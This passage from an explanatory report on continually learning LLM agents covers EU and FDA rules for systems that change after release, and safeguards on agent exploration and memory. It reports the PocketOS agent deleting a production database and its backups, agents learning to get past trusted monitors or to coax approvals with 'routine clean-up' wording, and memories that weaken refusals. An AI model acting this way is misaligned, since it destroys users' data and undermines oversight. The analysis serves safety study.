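The essay discusses two alternatives. Developers could test real agents at intervals during use, which is expensive, or test without realistic memories and hope the results carry over. The essay expresses cautious optimism that the second option will be good enough for agents whose lessons are readable text and whose behaviour can't move far from the tested version. The experiments on stored memories suggest this is a little too optimistic, since harmless notes in plain text were enough to weaken refusals.

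### European rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act provides for systems that learn after release. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets those requirements.

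These requirements don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The previous date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

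A provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains that this is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. On its own, this rule could require a new assessment every time a system learned something important.

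The Act therefore makes an exception. Under the 2024 wording of the European Commission's *Article 43*, since amended by the Omnibus, changes in a learning system don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them in advance.

Suppose a hiring system learns from new applications, and its provider has assessed it for accuracy between 88% and 93%, with a gap of at most three percentage points between men and women. The system can learn within those limits without a new assessment. If the gap grows to five points, the exception no longer covers the change. The provider is in effect assessing a range of possible systems, which is close to what Pacchiardi and colleagues want from a map of reachable behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative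 therefore goes somewhat too far in claiming that current governance frameworks assume a finished product.

CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broad definition leaves more room for later changes. Under the 2024 wording of Article 43, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems also carry out the assessment themselves. A company could therefore set loose limits on later changes and then confirm that its own system stays within them, although regulators can still intervene.

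The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if a hiring system rejects most applicants from one university, the company will have little evidence of how well those applicants would have done, and training on its later hires would confirm the bias. The provision addresses harm from what the system learns, while harm from a single exploratory action would fall under more general requirements, such as those on risk management and human oversight.

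Providers must also monitor their systems after release. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Omnibus kept this duty, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

Checking each system separately can miss harm caused by the way systems interact. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risks of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards, with alarms set partly from the first system's risk scores. The first system's provider updates it within an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the second system.

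The Act's approach fits general-purpose assistants less well. CERRE points out that they usually have no initial conformity assessment for a specific purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a change. The server agent would probably not count as high-risk if it looked after an online shop. An agent with broad access might also start doing high-risk work, such as ranking job applicants, even though no company deployed it for that purpose. CERRE asks for guidance on who would then be responsible.

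The law on trials with users is also unclear. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but general-purpose models seem to have none. CERRE warns that treating every outside test as a release would be a heavy burden, while a loose reading would weaken the Act. Online reinforcement learning would raise this question constantly, because each new version is tested on users while they use it as a product.

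### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices, but reviews the planned changes itself. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with a new device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

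A plan has three parts: the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In a webinar on the previous version, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency officials said the plan should state whether updates happen automatically and whether they apply to every device or only locally. For automatic updates, they suggested setting clear limits on how far the device may change. They also recommended including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

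One example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to make the system faster, provided that its accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The manufacturer retrains it, makes it 20% faster and finds its accuracy statistically equivalent to the original's, so it needs no new application. If the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't include that change.

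The risk assessment compares each changed version with the device as it was before any changes. If the device started at 95% accuracy and a changed version could be at most one percentage point less accurate than this baseline, accuracy could never fall below 94%. If each version were instead compared with the previous one, ten updates could reduce accuracy to 85%. A fixed baseline is a good safeguard against drift, and it would be just as useful for software that isn't a medical device.

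The rest of the approach would be hard to apply to a general agent. An imaging system has one job and a few measures of success. A plan for the server agent could allow it to restart services faster, but a plan to "learn whatever helps with customers' tasks" is neither specific nor testable. The manufacturer also has to test each change before relying on it, which limits how quickly a device can learn.

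### Responsibility for a model that users change

Some rules, including parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which is a rough way to identify the most capable models. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that this method becomes less reliable if smaller models can gain dangerous abilities while in use.

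Learning in use can also make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, another company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may have had no way of noticing the change, and the developer, who knows much more about such risks, no longer controls what the model learns. Regulators could monitor each user's copy, which would create privacy problems, or restrict how developers let their models change.

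### Was the assumption ever true?

One objection is that released products have never really stayed the same. Developers regularly replace models and run A/B tests on users, and several AI companies offer memory features, as Wilf-Townsend notes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes that developers reveal little about how often their models change. If safety testing has worked despite these changes, continual learning may not be such a break with the past.

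The objection is factually right, but some kinds of change are harder to test than others. When a developer replaces a model, someone decides to release a particular version, which can be tested first. Such tests can miss problems, as they did with GPT-4o's sycophantic update, but OpenAI could at least run them and later restore the old version. When an agent learns by itself from each customer, nobody decides on a release, and there may be as many versions as customers.

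Memory is therefore the more worrying part of the objection. A safety test with an empty memory shows how an agent behaves for a new user, but perhaps not for someone who has used it for a year. Stored notes alone can weaken refusals, so the assumption that a model stays the same can already fail badly when its weights are frozen. This is a reason to start testing agents with realistic memories now, without waiting for models that update their own weights.

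Future weight updates may also reach the public more slowly than the warnings imply. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents whose learning is both unlimited and unreadable. The paper suggests that they may instead keep such agents for their own staff and trusted partners, and regularly release tested snapshots to everyone else. The public would then use models that change only between releases, while the agents that have changed most since their last full test would be used inside the companies that build them.

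## Limiting the harm from learning in use

Developers can limit the harm from an agent that learns in use by restricting what it tries and by controlling what it retains from the experience. The best-known list of remedies, from 2016, is almost entirely about what the agent tries.

### The remedies of 2016

Amodei and colleagues described six approaches to safe exploration, and each has a counterpart in language-model agents.

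One way to limit the harm is to change what the agent maximises. Instead of maximising the average reward, it could maximise the worst case, keep the chance of a very bad result below a limit, or accept a lower average in return for less variation. In the server example, trying the configuration edit saved an average of 390 minutes over a hundred hangs. Suppose the edit also has a 0.1% chance of wiping the database, and the designer counts a wiped database as 100,000 lost minutes. The expected loss is 100 minutes, which is less than the 390 saved. An agent that maximises the average would therefore still try the edit, but one that rejects any action with more than a 0.01% chance of permanent loss would not.

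This works only if the agent knows the 0.1%, and it is least likely to know such a number for an action it has never tried. It may also need many attempts to learn it. If one edit in 10,000 wipes a database, a batch of 5,000 recorded edits has a 61% chance of containing no such case. Training on a batch without one would make the edits look safe, however heavily the objective penalised disasters.

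Demonstrations reduce the need to explore, and language models already get many of them from pretraining and imitation. Designers can also limit how far an agent's trials depart from the experts' behaviour. A deployed agent could get more demonstrations by reading engineers' repair logs or by asking a person, as in the theorems about mentors. But a log of finished repairs includes few of the times an engineer decided to leave something alone. The notes that weakened refusals in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues also recorded few decisions not to act.

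The agent can also practise in simulation, which for a deployed server agent means trying the edit on a copy of the customer's machine. Amodei and colleagues suggested that agents could learn about dangers this way and then explore more cautiously in the real world. They also foresaw systems that alternate between learning and deployment, and noted that these are difficult to update because the real-world records come from an older policy, while simulations of the new policy get some of the consequences wrong.

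Bounded exploration lets the agent try anything within an area where the worst result is tolerable. A small drone high above the ground can attempt strange manoeuvres because a person or another program has time to rescue it. A server agent can run any command on a machine that has an hourly snapshot and no connection to anything else. The weak point is the boundary. At PocketOS, for example, the agent's access turned out to include the production database and its backups.

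Another approach relies on a trusted policy, such as a proven recovery routine, and a model that predicts what each action will do. The agent may take any action from which the trusted policy could recover, so an aircraft may dive as long as it can still pull out in time. For the server agent, the trusted policy could be a tested script that restores the machine from a backup, and the agent could do anything that leaves the script working. Deleting the backup would break this rule. Changing a password the script uses would also break it, though that effect is much harder to foresee.

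Finally, the agent can ask a person to check risky actions. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might take exploratory actions too often or too fast for people to check. The agent would therefore need to recognise which actions are risky and have something safe to do while it waits. The server agent can restart the service until someone replies, but recognising risk is harder. By its own account, the PocketOS agent guessed instead of verifying, and an agent won't ask for a check if it doesn't notice that it is guessing.

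### Limits on trials

These limits work best in combination, because each one fails in different circumstances. Shao and colleagues' checklist for agents that modify themselves requires a sandbox for all code, with hard limits on computing power, memory, network and file access. It also requires human approval for high-stakes operations, such as file writes and calls to other software. They describe such measures as necessary but not sufficient.

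Nobody could approve every file write by a busy agent. Suppose 1,000 server agents each take 300 actions a day, and a person needs 20 seconds to check one. Checking them all would take 1,667 hours a day, or full-time work for 208 people. If only one action in 500 is irreversible, checking just those would take three hours and twenty minutes a day. But software has to pick them out, and if it misses one in a hundred of them, six irreversible actions go unchecked every day.

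Making more actions reversible reduces the number that need approval. For example, a file system can keep deleted files for 30 days, and a mail program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. This also lets the agent explore more, because a failed trial does little lasting harm. But some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a password or showing a customer someone else's medical record. For these, the agent needs restricted permissions or a person's approval.

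Staged environments limit how far a mistake spreads. The agent first tries a new procedure on a copy, then on a few real servers, then on the rest. Suppose a command would destroy data on 5% of a company's 1,000 servers. If the agent runs it on 20 of them first, there is a 64% chance that at least one loses data, and the agent can stop after damaging one or two servers instead of 50. This only works if the failure shows up quickly. A missing backup may go unnoticed until someone needs it, long after the procedure has reached every server.

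An agent that learns may also learn to get around these limits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses this problem for trusted monitors, models that developers trust to check another model's outputs. If the agent sees the monitor's scores and learns from them, it is effectively training to get past the monitor. The essay therefore recommends keeping the monitor's weights fixed, giving it very little access to the agent's memories, and preventing the monitor and agent from interacting. It leaves open how difficult this separation will be.

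Human approval has a similar weakness. If engineers approve requests faster when the agent calls them "routine clean-up", an agent rewarded for speed will learn to use that phrase more often.

### Limits on lessons

An agent's learning can be delayed. The agent could work all day with fixed notes and weights while its developer collects the day's experience. At night the developer could discard some of it, let a copy learn from the rest, and release the copy only if it passes a set of tests. The checklist from Shao and colleagues includes safety tests before any self-modified part goes live, a permanent log of every change, labelled checkpoints known to be safe, and human review of any attempt to change the agent's basic goals.

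Delay also holds back useful lessons. If one agent discovers that a software update corrupts databases, the others may install the update before they hear about it. A developer could let warnings through immediately and hold back shortcuts until the tests have run, because a false warning usually wastes time while a bad shortcut can destroy data.

The essay also describes a stricter filter, which withholds each update until a monitor approves the agent's output. If the monitor rejects an output, the agent produces another and learns nothing from the rejected one. According to the essay, this should not greatly reduce the agent's abilities. The filter would keep the agent from learning from plainly bad actions, but a quick repair made without a backup would pass unless the monitor checked for the backup.

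Developers can also cap drift by limiting how differently the agent may behave from the version they tested. A common measure is the KL divergence, which for a single decision is

D = sum over actions a of p_now(a) × log(p_now(a) / p_released(a))

Here p_released(a) is the probability that the released version takes action a, and p_now(a) is the current probability. D is zero if these probabilities have not changed. If the released version skipped the backup in 1% of repairs and the agent now skips it in 2%, D is about 0.004 for that decision. If the agent now skips it in 36%, D is about 1.0.

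A cap on the average D could still allow such a large change. If only one decision in 1,000 concerns a backup and the agent's other decisions haven't changed, the average is only 0.001. D also doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. An agent that went from making backups in 1% of repairs to making them in 36% would have the same D as one that went from 36% to 1%. Comparing the agent with the released version, as the FDA's change plans do for medical devices, at least prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed.

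Another option, suggested in the essay, is daily character training, which teaches a model the values and behaviour its developer wants. The essay expresses cautious optimism that better methods will make a model's character harder to override. There is little evidence yet on how well daily training would work. Shao and colleagues tried a single round of safety training on 1,000 pairs of examples, and it only partly repaired the agent. They note that this training needs outside data, extra computing and human supervision, which makes the agent less autonomous.

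### Bounded and readable updates

The essay is part of a series, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, which distinguishes updates by how far they can change the agent and how easily people can understand them. Updates are unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that developers tested extensively before release. They are legible if people can see what the agent has learned, and opaque if they can't. Both are matters of degree.

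For example, if a frozen model keeps a notes file of at most 50 plain-language entries, its updates are readable and fairly tightly bounded. If a developer instead retrains the model's weights every night for a year with no limit on the total change, the updates are likely to be unbounded and opaque. A strict cap on the total change would bound them but leave them opaque. Text is usually easier to read than weights, but according to the essay, researchers may be able to interpret some weight changes.

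If updates are bounded and readable, developers can look for changes in the agent's goals, notice when a lesson spreads from one copy to another, and remove memories if the agent strays too far. According to the essay, all the risks it describes are much more severe without these options, and opaque memories shared by many copies are a particular concern.

Storing lessons as text has its own dangers. An agent whose lessons are all in ordinary files can copy those files to start another agent, without stealing any model weights. The essay acknowledges this but treats the spread of lessons through opaque shared memory as the greater concern. Readable notes can also be harmful without looking harmful, as the experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed.

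The essay argues that these risks make companies unlikely to publicly offer agents with unbounded, opaque updates, especially if readable methods are good enough to automate most white-collar jobs, which it describes as plausible. But it also predicts that developers of open-source models will release agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is common. If those agents are much more capable, other companies may feel they have to do the same.

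Some work may also be impossible without unbounded updates. The essay quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who describes open-ended continual learning as something like what humans have done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields of knowledge and then building further fields on them, with no outside help. Byrnes believes language models can't do this at all, but he expects that if they can, it would require continual changes to the weights.

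His reason is that models struggle with large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything in their pretraining. An agent that learned only through text would have to fit centuries of new ideas into its context window. Searching its notes and reading only the relevant ones may not solve this. A person who has to look up every concept in a field can't work in it very well, and the same may be true of a model.

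No one has directly tested Byrnes's argument. Most jobs don't require founding a new science. A server agent, for example, needs to remember a few thousand facts about particular machines, which can be stored as text. If Byrnes is right about weights, the pressure for unbounded updates should be strongest in research, including AI research.

### What the tested remedies achieved

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for several of the declines they had found. The table shows how much safety each one restored.

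| System and measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with notes, refused malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Same agent, produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Automatically improved workflow, refused malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Same workflow, produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Self-trained model, gave safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

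Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals, but it didn't make the agent less useful. The agent's success rate on 50 software faults, which learning had raised from 46% to 60%, stayed at 60% with the instruction.

The workflow result comes from a program that searched for better ways to combine several calls to a model. The final workflow generated three answers and selected one. For malicious requests, it sometimes selected a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. The researchers added a safety instruction to the selection step, but they had to find the fault first, and the next round of improvement might create a different one.

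An instruction helped much more when agents took in outside tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. Even the most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3% of the samples. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 68.5%, but a weaker model, Qwen2.5-72B, improved noticeably less. At a 69% refusal rate, about 115 of the 371 samples would still get through.

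Xie and colleagues compared a safety instruction with their tool for correcting misleading notes. On question-and-answer tasks, an average of 76% of first-round responses were unsafe with neither, 56% with the instruction, and 38% with the correction tool and web search. Biased feedback weakened the instruction's effect. By the third round, 70% of responses with the instruction were unsafe when simulated users praised risky shortcuts, compared with 55% when they gave no feedback.

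Neither remedy helped much on tasks where agents carried out procedures with tools. The instruction lowered the average first-round rate from 76% to 72%, and the correction tool lowered it to 69%. Xie and colleagues also tested two of the models on these tasks with no memory, and both were about as unsafe as before, so correcting the notes could hardly have solved the problem for them. On the questions, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 67% with misleading notes and 27% without any.

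Storing refusals can make an agent less useful. When Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into an agent's experience, storing refusals led it to complete fewer harmless tasks, while storing only cases in which it had carried out the harmful task made it steadily less safe. In the household tests, storing a mixture of both kinds of note gave results in between.

Because most requests are harmless, an agent that refuses too much can turn away many harmless requests for each harmful action it prevents. Suppose 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, and storing refusals stops the agent from carrying out two of them but makes it refuse 3% of the harmless ones. It then refuses about 300 harmless requests to prevent two harmful actions. That is worthwhile if each action would wipe a database, but not if each would produce a rude email. An unnecessary refusal can also do damage, as when a server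 agent declines to restart a hospital's booking system.

Waiting for the agent to recover on its own doesn't seem to work either. In a longer run by Zhao and colleagues, an agent built on Qwen3-32B learned from harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps. Its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to the starting level. The increase is small, but nothing in the agent's experience worked to reverse it.

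### One full disk

Suppose a customer's online shop stops working because its disk is full. The server agent deletes a large folder named "old", which contains the only backup of the shop's orders, and has the shop running again in four minutes. The customer gives the agent a high rating, and the agent writes a note: "When a disk is full, delete the old folder."

The agent's trial has already done harm by deleting the backup. The lesson the agent recorded could do more, because if it follows that note on other servers, it will delete other customers' backups too.

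| Safeguard | The deleted backup | The bad habit |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to delete backups | Prevents it, if the system recognises the folder as a backup | May prevent it, though the agent could learn a way around the block |
| Deleted files kept for 30 days | Reverses it, if someone notices in time | Leaves the note in place |
| Trial on a copy of the server | Probably misses it, because the shop works on the copy too | Probably strengthens it |
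| Approval before deletion | Prevents it, if the engineer checks the folder | Prevents this success from teaching it |
| Tests before the note takes effect | Too late | Prevents it, if a test includes a full disk and a sole backup |
| Restored checkpoint and notes | Cannot bring it back | Removes it, until the agent learns it again |

A checkpoint can repair only the habit, because it is a copy of the agent and the backup was on the customer's disk. In the earlier notation, restoring the agent returns its internal state z to an earlier value but doesn't change the disk. Here the agent learned by writing a note, which left its weights unchanged, so the operator also has to restore an earlier copy of the notes. Restoring a snapshot of the disk would bring back the orders but not remove the habit, so the agent could delete them again.

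Restoring the agent also erases anything it learned from the mistake, so the operator should add a correction, such as "Before deleting an old folder, check that another backup exists." If the agent's reward depends only on speed and ratings, the operator should change the reward too, as Cursor did when Composer began avoiding edits.

If the agent had already turned its note into a clean-up script, deleting the note would leave the script running. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between blocking an action, repairing the memory that caused it, and repairing everything derived from that memory. They cite SkillJack, a study of attacks on agents' skills, in which 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still succeeded after the original poisoned records were deleted.

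Limits on trials and limits on lessons also have different deadlines. A limit on trials has to work before the command runs, which at three in the morning may mean within seconds. A limit on lessons has to work before an agent with the note next encounters a full disk. For one agent with one customer, that may be months away. But if 1,000 agents share the note immediately, and each has a 1% chance of encountering a full disk on a given day, about ten will have a chance to repeat the mistake within a day.

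### What learning in use can make safer

The same ability to learn lets developers correct mistakes faster. Suppose an agent mishandles a certain kind of disk and harms 20 customers a day. If the agent is frozen and its developer fixes the mistake in the next quarterly release, 90 days later, 1,800 customers will have been harmed. If the developer can teach the agent the correction overnight, the mistake will harm about 20. Developers can already respond quickly by changing a frozen model's instructions, but the essay suggests that retraining could be a more robust fix.

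Some dangers are also too local for any developer to teach before release. For example, an agent might discover, perhaps just by reading the script, that a colleague's script overwrites the database after a configuration edit. If the agent records this, every later repair on that machine becomes safer. Without memory, it would have to reread the script before every repair, and might at some point skip that step.

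Readable memory also gives monitors a record of what an agent believes between tasks, which they can check alongside its actions and, in many systems, its written reasoning. If the agent writes "this customer's backups are unnecessary" in its notes, a monitor can raise an alarm before the agent deletes anything.

According to the essay, memory should also improve an agent's explanations of its own behaviour, as long as the agent is honest. Developers often remove a model's earlier reasoning from its context, so it may lack the information to explain its actions later. At PocketOS, the founder had to ask the agent for its reasons after the deletion. A note written beforehand, such as "I assume this volume belongs to the test system", would have been better evidence and might have let someone correct the assumption.
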